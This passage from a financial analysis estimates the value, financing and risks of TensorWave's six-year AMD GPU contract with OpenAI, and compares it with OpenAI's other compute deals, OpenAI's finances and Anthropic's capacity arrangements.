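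TensorWave probably can't charge that much. It has never run a site of this size, customers have to do more work to use AMD's software, and a buyer that commits for six years normally gets a better price than one that commits for four. At $24 million per megawatt, TensorWave would collect more than three times its estimated costs, and OpenAI could have found another supplier willing to take less. The lower half of the range, $27 billion to about $40 billion, looks more likely. The main reason to think the price could be higher is the shortage of computing capacity in late 2026.

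If TensorWave's chips count toward OpenAI's warrant, the estimated $5.5 billion of AMD shares would cover about a fifth of a $27 billion contract.

### TensorWave's own money

TensorWave raised $100 million in May 2025 and $350 million in June 2026. The investment firm Magnetar and AMD Ventures led the second round, and TensorWave listed Maverick Silicon, Nexus Venture Partners and Western Frontier as the other investors. The round valued the company at $1.55 billion, nearly four times its valuation a year earlier, according to *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival* (Dina, 2026).

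The $450 million from the two rounds is less than 6% of the estimated equipment cost, and TensorWave has already spent some of it. It raised the $350 million partly to install MI355X GPUs for other customers. The MI355X is an older model than the one OpenAI is getting.

As of early December 2026, TensorWave has not announced a loan for the OpenAI sites, and Dina's report on the contract mentions no lender. TensorWave may have arranged a loan privately, or it may be using the signed contract to look for one. Magnetar could help, because it lends to neoclouds as well as investing in them. CoreWeave (2026) lists a Magnetar loan of $281 million at an effective rate of 12%.

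### Borrowing against chips and a contract

Neoclouds usually borrow this kind of money through delayed-draw term loans. The lender commits to lend up to a maximum amount, and the company draws the money in stages as equipment arrives. CoreWeave has used these loans since 2023, and its filings describe them in detail.

CoreWeave typically creates a separate subsidiary for each loan. The subsidiary owns the GPUs and the right to the customer's payments. It borrows against both, and the loan agreement limits its other borrowing and its payments to CoreWeave. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this money repays the loan before CoreWeave receives what is left. The subsidiary also pays about 0.5% a year on money it has arranged to borrow but not yet drawn.

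The lenders also set warning levels. Under a $3.1 billion loan from May, described in CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the subsidiary's income after operating costs has to be at least 1.35 times its loan payments. For an $8.5 billion loan from March, CoreWeave needs a ratio of only 1.15.

The March loan has easier terms because Meta is the customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the Meta contracts behind it are worth at least $19 billion. The loan's effective interest rate, including fees, is 7%, compared with 9 to 15% for loans that CoreWeave itself guarantees. Lambda, another neocloud, borrowed $1.0 billion in October at 6.78%. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) attributes that rate to the strong credit ratings of Lambda's two customers.

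Lenders have been more cautious about OpenAI. CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan in 2025 to buy equipment for its services to OpenAI, and its effective interest rate was 9% in March 2026. On another CoreWeave loan, lenders advanced 90% of the equipment cost for one group of contracts and 75% for a second. Cape Fear Advisors cites reports that the first group was Microsoft's and the second OpenAI's.

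TensorWave will probably pay more than 9% interest. CoreWeave is a large listed company that can promise to cover a subsidiary's debts, while a promise from TensorWave would add little to the value of the chips and the contract. A better comparison may be CoreWeave's first loan of this type, which dates from July 2023, when the company was much smaller, and costs 15%.

Lenders also know less about what used AMD systems would sell for. BTW Media reports that one lender, Upper90, committed up to $400 million to General Compute, a startup that mainly uses SambaNova's chips, though only $100 million of that was available at first. Some lenders will evidently accept unfamiliar hardware, but TensorWave needs more than ten times as much.

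Borrowing conditions in late 2026 depend heavily on collateral. In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt at current yields (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Later that month, its unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9%. But in early December, investors placed more than $8 billion of orders for a $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan backed by GPUs and a Meta contract. OpenAI's contract should help TensorWave borrow in the same way, though less than a Meta contract would.

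### Filling the gap

CoreWeave's August loan covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If TensorWave could borrow the same share for all $8 billion of equipment, it would borrow $5.6 billion and have to find another $2.4 billion, more than five times what it raised in its last two rounds.

Selling shares is the simplest way to raise $2.4 billion, but at June's valuation the new investors would own 61% of the company. The OpenAI contract has presumably raised that valuation. TensorWave can also raise the money gradually. If it pays 30% of the equipment cost itself, it needs about $53 million for a 10-megawatt hall, and the $350 million round would have covered about 67 megawatts.

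OpenAI could pay some of the money in advance. CoreWeave said customers had prepaid on "70% of our deals" in 2026, and Microsoft agreed to prepay a fifth of its contract with IREN. A prepayment of 9% on a $27 billion contract would cover TensorWave's $2.4 billion. OpenAI would then take a risk on a small supplier and would probably want a discount.

Equipment makers also lend to their customers. In March, CoreWeave owed them $4.7 billion for equipment it had bought on credit, and the effective interest rate on that debt and its software financing was 10%. Dell, Supermicro or another maker of Helios racks could offer TensorWave similar terms. AMD could guarantee some of the borrowing, as it agreed to do for the first phase of the Fermi site, but it hasn't announced any such support for the OpenAI sites.

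### A repayment example

Suppose TensorWave borrows $5.6 billion at 10% and repays it in equal monthly payments over four and a half years, about the same period as CoreWeave's recent guaranteed loans. The payment is:

Monthly payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate (0.10 ÷ 12, or 0.83%), and n is the number of payments, 54. The payment is $129 million a month, or $1.55 billion a year. TensorWave would repay $7.0 billion in all, including $1.4 billion in interest.

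| Interest rate | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $121 million | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | $129 million | $1.4 billion |
| 15% | $143 million | $2.1 billion |

The interest rate has only a modest effect on TensorWave's monthly payment because the company repays the loan quickly. At 15% interest, the payment is 18% higher than at 7%.

At IREN's price per megawatt, OpenAI would pay TensorWave $4.4 billion a year. TensorWave would spend about $1.6 billion of that on rent, electricity, staff and repairs, leaving $2.8 billion to cover loan payments of $1.55 billion. That is 1.8 times the loan payments, above the 1.35 that CoreWeave's lenders required in May. The ratio would fall below 1.35 only if OpenAI paid less than about $3.7 billion a year, or $8.1 million per megawatt.

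A lender therefore has more reason to worry about whether TensorWave can open the sites and OpenAI can keep paying than about whether the rent is high enough.

### The loan, the contract and the life of the chips

In this example, TensorWave finishes repaying the loan 18 months before OpenAI's contract ends, if repayment and the six-year term start together. For those 18 months, it keeps the $129 million a month it had been paying lenders, or $2.3 billion in total. That is slightly less than the $2.4 billion it had to provide at the start, so its investors would need until the end of the contract to recover nearly all of that money from the freed payments. Any surplus TensorWave earns while repaying the loan would be additional.

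CoreWeave's August loan is riskier for its lenders. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, compared with 4.5 points on the May loan. Part of the extra point probably compensates lenders for the risk that CoreWeave can't find new customers in time. TensorWave's lenders would face that risk only if OpenAI left early.

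Companies account for chips' loss of value through depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. CoreWeave has assumed six years since 2023, when it raised its estimate from five, citing improvements in hardware, software and data center design. For $8 billion of equipment, a six-year schedule produces an expense of $1.33 billion a year, compared with $2 billion on a four-year schedule. Changing the schedule alters TensorWave's reported profit but not its cash.

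TensorWave can profitably run a working chip until the rent customers pay for it falls below the cost of housing and powering it. That cost is about $3.5 million per megawatt a year, so the rent would have to fall by 64% from IREN's price before the chips became worthless to TensorWave.

A fall that large within six years is quite possible. Epoch AI's estimates put the cost of CoreWeave's Texas site at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. If buildings cost $12 million per megawatt, TensorWave's sites would cost about $11,000 per H100-equivalent. Some of that drop reflects AMD's lower prices rather than technical progress, but it comes within about two years of CoreWeave's purchase. If a 2029 chip cuts the cost by the same proportion, few customers will want the MI455X at its original price in 2033.

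### Who loses if something goes wrong

Late delivery would hurt TensorWave first. CoreWeave describes nearly all its revenue as take-or-pay, but its customers have to pay only for capacity it has made available. Under its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI can also cancel an order that is delayed 30 days by an event outside CoreWeave's control, and recover fees it has paid for services it hasn't received. TensorWave's contract may be different, but OpenAI has little reason to accept weaker protection from a smaller supplier.

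TensorWave's loss would depend on whether the buildings or AMD's racks were late. If the buildings were ready but the racks weren't, TensorWave could owe up to $97 million a month in rent for empty halls. It would owe little on the loan, because it wouldn't have drawn most of the money. If the racks arrived before the buildings were ready, TensorWave could avoid much of the rent but might have to start loan repayments of up to $129 million a month for machines in storage. Under the March loan to CoreWeave, repayment for a site that misses its delivery deadline can still start on a set date.

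If TensorWave were late, OpenAI would lose time rather than money. OpenAI would have to do without the capacity or rent it elsewhere, possibly at the much higher prices that CoreWeave charges for short contracts.

If OpenAI failed to pay, the result would be far worse, because TensorWave's lenders would lose money too. Two years into the example loan, TensorWave would still owe $3.4 billion. Its lenders could take the GPUs, but they would have to recover 43% of the original $8 billion to be repaid in full. They would be trying to sell or rent out about 121,000 used AMD GPUs just after one of the largest buyers of computing had stopped paying its bills, when CoreWeave, Oracle and OpenAI's other suppliers would also have spare machines.

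TensorWave's shareholders, including AMD, would probably lose their entire investment in that case. The landlords would lose a tenant, but they could find a new one more easily than the lenders could sell the chips, because a building with power and cooling can house any company's hardware. If AMD had guaranteed the loan, it would have to cover the lenders' losses just as its own sales to OpenAI stopped.

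Falling rental prices would cost OpenAI money at first, because it would be paying a price agreed in 2026 while competitors rented better chips for less. It might then press TensorWave for a lower price, and TensorWave would find that hard to refuse if OpenAI were nearly its only customer. But a lower rent wouldn't necessarily reduce TensorWave's loan payments. Under one of CoreWeave's loans, for example, certain repayments stay at their original level even if the customer renegotiates, unless the lenders agree to a change.

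When OpenAI's six-year contract ends, the risk of low prices passes to TensorWave. Neoclouds tend to rent buildings for much longer than they rent out the chips inside them. Cape Fear Advisors puts CoreWeave's leases at 12 to 15 years and its long customer contracts at four or five. If TensorWave signs 15-year leases at Fermi's price for all the OpenAI sites, it will owe $10.4 billion in rent for the nine years after that contract ends.

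## How the deal fits OpenAI's other computing contracts

TensorWave's 457 megawatts are a quarter to a third of the power OpenAI used for computing at the end of 2025, but about 3% of the capacity it has under contract. OpenAI's suppliers have yet to build most of that contracted capacity, and OpenAI's revenue will have to grow several times to pay for it.

### The main contracts

Cloud companies such as Oracle and TensorWave provide OpenAI with working computers. AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia provide chips that still have to be housed in a building. The developer SB Energy provides buildings with power but without chips.

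The sizes and terms of the largest cloud contracts come mainly from *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, a September article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site. Most of the values come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally based on suppliers' filings and company announcements.

| Supplier | What OpenAI gets | Size | Length | Stated value | Status in late 2026 |
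|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Computers, mostly with Nvidia chips | 6 gigawatts | About 5 years for the largest contract, according to press reports | About $300 billion | Partly running, mostly in development |
| Microsoft | Computers, mostly with Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $250 billion | Partly running |
| Amazon | Computers with Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium | Includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium | 8 years | $138 billion | Partly running |
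| CoreWeave | Computers with Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | About 5 years for the first contract | About $22 billion | Partly running |
| Cerebras | Computers with Cerebras's own chips | 750 megawatts when first announced | Deliveries through 2028 | About $20 billion | Partly running |
| TensorWave | Computers with AMD chips | 457 megawatts | 6 years | Not disclosed | Signed, nothing running |
| AMD | Chips | 6 gigawatts | Not disclosed | "Tens of billions" | First racks running |
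| Broadcom | Chips that OpenAI helped design | 10 gigawatts planned | Through 2029 | Not disclosed | 1.3 gigawatts planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Nvidia | Chips | 10 gigawatts | Not disclosed | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |
| SB Energy, Ohio | Buildings and power for Nvidia chips | 10 gigawatts of power, 8 of IT capacity | 20 years | Not disclosed | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
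| SB Energy, Texas | Buildings and power | 1.2 gigawatts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Under construction |

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion of that, and CoreWeave and Cerebras for the other $42.4 billion. The total leaves out AMD, Broadcom and the building leases, and it predates the TensorWave announcement by two days. At an estimated price of $27 billion to $55 billion, the TensorWave deal would add roughly 4 to 8% to the total.

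The Ohio campus is the largest single site in the table. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate it. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that construction should continue through 2032. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts and could reportedly owe SB Energy up to $105 billion if OpenAI gave up the lease and SB Energy, unable to find another tenant, had to sell the site at a loss.

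OpenAI is also building a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia for itself. It is spending $30 billion on the site (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*), excluding GPUs and other hardware (*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*). The site should come online in 2028.

### What is running and what is only signed

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), an April blog post, announced that the company had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that "securing" meant signing contracts.

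OpenAI had far less computing capacity running than it had under contract. Its data center program, Stargate, began as a venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that only one of the program's seven US sites, in Abilene, Texas, was operating in April, at about 600 megawatts. Epoch AI now lists Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT capacity. OpenAI also uses computers from Microsoft, CoreWeave and others, and says it was using 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

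OpenAI has not yet committed to buying all of the capacity behind some of the largest figures in the table. AMD's filing shows a binding commitment for only the first of its 6 gigawatts. AI CERTs, a training company, describes Nvidia's 10-gigawatt agreement as a letter of intent. Nvidia and OpenAI signed that letter before OpenAI leased the Ohio campus, so the letter and the lease may partly cover the same chips.

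OpenAI has also given up capacity it had planned to use. OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft then arranged to lease the undeveloped part of the site, with about 700 megawatts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI also paused a project in the UK because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

These decisions show that OpenAI's announced plans can change within months, though not that it would break a signed contract. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for OpenAI's largest contracts, which total $688 billion and are with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, so it is unknown how easily OpenAI could leave them. OpenAI can cancel part of its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

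### TensorWave's share of the total

The sizes in the table, plus Georgia, add up to about 50 gigawatts, which is far too high. That total includes the Ohio campus as a building and perhaps again as Nvidia chips. It probably also includes TensorWave's capacity twice, because the same GPUs are part of AMD's 6 gigawatts.

A safer total adds only the Ohio lease from August to the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI had contracted in the United States by April. It excludes the chip agreements, because most of the buildings that will house those chips are already counted, and the Georgia project, because OpenAI is building it for itself. Some double counting may remain, since OpenAI hasn't published a full breakdown of the April figure.

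OpenAI rarely specifies whether its gigawatt totals measure IT capacity or facility power. The table therefore compares each total with both TensorWave's 457 megawatts of IT capacity and its estimated 594 megawatts of facility power.

| OpenAI's total | TensorWave's share, if the total is IT capacity | TensorWave's share, if the total is facility power |
|---|---|---|
| In use at the end of 2025: 1.9 gigawatts | 24% | 31% |
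| Under contract in the US, April 2026: 10 gigawatts | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| The April contracts plus Ohio: 18 gigawatts of IT capacity or 20 of facility power | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Planned for 2030: 30 gigawatts | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The contracts probably refer to facility power. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced the Texas lease as 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects 857 megawatts of IT capacity for the same site, none of it online in July. But 1.2 gigawatts divided by 857 megawatts is 1.4, Epoch AI's default ratio of facility power to IT capacity, so Epoch AI may have just assumed that OpenAI meant facility power.

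The first row is almost a year out of date. If OpenAI's power use doubled in 2026, TensorWave's sites would equal 12 to 16% of the new total. If it tripled, as it did in each of the two previous years, they would equal 8 to 10%. The share will be even smaller when TensorWave finishes in early 2028, but the contract would still be one of the larger additions due before then.

### Why OpenAI would rent from TensorWave

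Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said the deal advances the partnership with AMD, which is the only reason OpenAI has given publicly. He took charge of the company's data centers and computing in October 2026, about a month before TensorWave announced the contract, so much of the negotiation may have taken place before he took over.

OpenAI has also said it needs more computing capacity. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in the summer that the company had to "make hard decisions on what models we actually train". He wasn't talking about TensorWave. The other reasons below are inferences from OpenAI's situation.

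Speed is probably the deal's most important contribution. The Ohio and Georgia campuses won't provide any computing until 2028. If TensorWave keeps to its schedule, it will have delivered all 457 megawatts by early that year, more than half the capacity planned for Ohio's first phase. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, in its 2027 fiscal year, but 鲍 and 张 report its warning that land, power and finished buildings will determine when that capacity starts working. Under the TensorWave deal, TensorWave has to handle all three for OpenAI.

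OpenAI can also get chips from AMD if Nvidia can't supply enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. A customer that can run its models on AMD's chips doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's and can negotiate harder over their price.

The TensorWave contract by itself adds little to OpenAI's bargaining power with Nvidia. The Ohio campus will have more than 17 times as much IT capacity, all intended for Nvidia hardware, and OpenAI needs Nvidia's guarantee to build it. Any leverage OpenAI has comes from using AMD, Broadcom, Amazon and Cerebras together.

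Renting also means TensorWave and its lenders have to raise the roughly $8 billion for equipment. OpenAI will repay them through the rent, with interest and a profit for TensorWave, but can spread the cost over six years. OpenAI is still taking on ownership in Georgia, where it is leading the financing. 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) reported in July that the company was building more of its own data centers because Stargate had run into difficulties. OpenAI can finance only a limited number of those at once.

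OpenAI could have rented AMD computers from Oracle or Microsoft, larger companies that are both installing AMD's Helios racks, but those two already account for most of its contracted spending. TensorWave also had experience with AMD's chips and claimed to have secured sites, and these advantages may have mattered more than its size.

### What OpenAI takes on

OpenAI's engineers have to make its models run well on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and soon on Jalapeño too. Each needs its own kernels, and a new model may run fast on one before it runs properly on another. This work can take engineers away from other projects for months. The extra software work for AMD chips comes from the AMD partnership as a whole, and the TensorWave deal adds little to it because OpenAI already runs Helios racks and has agreed to buy far more of them.

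The supplier is a greater risk. TensorWave has about 35 megawatts today, no named sites for this contract and no announced loan. If it delivered nothing, OpenAI would lose about 3% of its contracted capacity, which it could probably replace eventually, though perhaps not in 2027. OpenAI can therefore take a chance on a company this small, and it may have accepted a higher risk of delay in exchange for a lower price.

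If the TensorWave contract doesn't allow for newer chips, six years is a long time to rent one generation. The 20-year Ohio lease, by contrast, covers buildings that Huang said can be "upgraded repeatedly with each new generation".

### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and about 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion. Some reports put the loss at $10.9 billion because they leave out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

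OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion, according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Its operating loss for the year was therefore about $21 billion, and it now loses almost two thirds of that amount in a single quarter.

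The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown too. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure had reportedly risen to $750 billion, amid concern that the investments were too large, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of $856 billion from a company presentation that month, but cautioned that this figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out. These forecasts presumably include payments under the $730.4 billion of signed contracts, so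 adding any of them to that total would count those payments twice.

The July presentation projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030. If that projection still holds, the $85 billion now expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. TensorWave expects to collect its full rent in those three years.

Investors have reasons to doubt that OpenAI can raise this much:

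- OpenAI has been struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has given investors more time, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The whole round would cover about six months of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027.
- It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.
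- It has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported.
- In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

OpenAI responds that its revenue is growing fast enough. It expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, and Brockman said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter. Its losses shrank relative to revenue, from $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, excluding pay in shares.

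Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told employees in July that the company had added more annualized revenue that month than in the entire second quarter. In *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, 赵 cites an estimate, based on her remark, that annualized revenue was approaching $60 billion by the end of July. It was about $50 billion two months later, so either the estimate or the remark was too optimistic.

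The forecast for 2027 is ambitious but not absurd. To reach $105 billion in revenue that year, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 30% every quarter through the end of 2027. It averaged about 27% a quarter over the past year. But such growth is harder to achieve at $30 billion a quarter than at $4 billion, and OpenAI has been cutting prices to win customers.

OpenAI's rent to TensorWave would be a small part of its expenses. At the estimated price, the rent would be between $4.5 billion and $9.2 billion a year, or 4 to 9% of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027. If this were its only commitment, OpenAI could pay it even if revenue fell far short of that forecast. But OpenAI also has to pay its other suppliers, and it owes Oracle alone about $300 billion, nearly half of Oracle's $638 billion order backlog.

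If OpenAI ran short of money, it would probably try to renegotiate or delay some contracts. It would have to treat Oracle and Microsoft carefully, because they run much of the computing OpenAI needs to serve its customers. TensorWave would have far less bargaining power. It would be best protected if its racks were full of work that OpenAI couldn't easily move elsewhere.

### How Anthropic obtains its capacity

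Anthropic relies more heavily than OpenAI on just two suppliers, Amazon and Google. The agreements it signed in the eleven months to September cover at least 14.8 gigawatts, of which those two provide 11, according to a tally by The Information cited in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to rent computers from Microsoft and SpaceX, lease buildings directly and buy AMD's chips.

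Anthropic appears to have less freedom than OpenAI to leave its computing contracts. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can end most or all of these if the supplier seriously breaches them. Its agreement with SpaceX is an exception, since either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic is better able to pay. Its operating loss last quarter was $567 million, and it raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, though it counts more of its sales through cloud partners than OpenAI does.

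Anthropic made a closely similar arrangement in August, when it signed six-year contracts for at least 460 megawatts with the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale, which use Nvidia's chips. Parekh values these contracts at $80 billion, or about $29 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, TensorWave's contract would be worth $79 billion, well above the estimated range. AMD's chips should cost less than Nvidia's, and Anthropic's true price per megawatt may be lower because 460 megawatts is only a minimum. Even so, the comparison makes the upper end of the TensorWave estimate more plausible.
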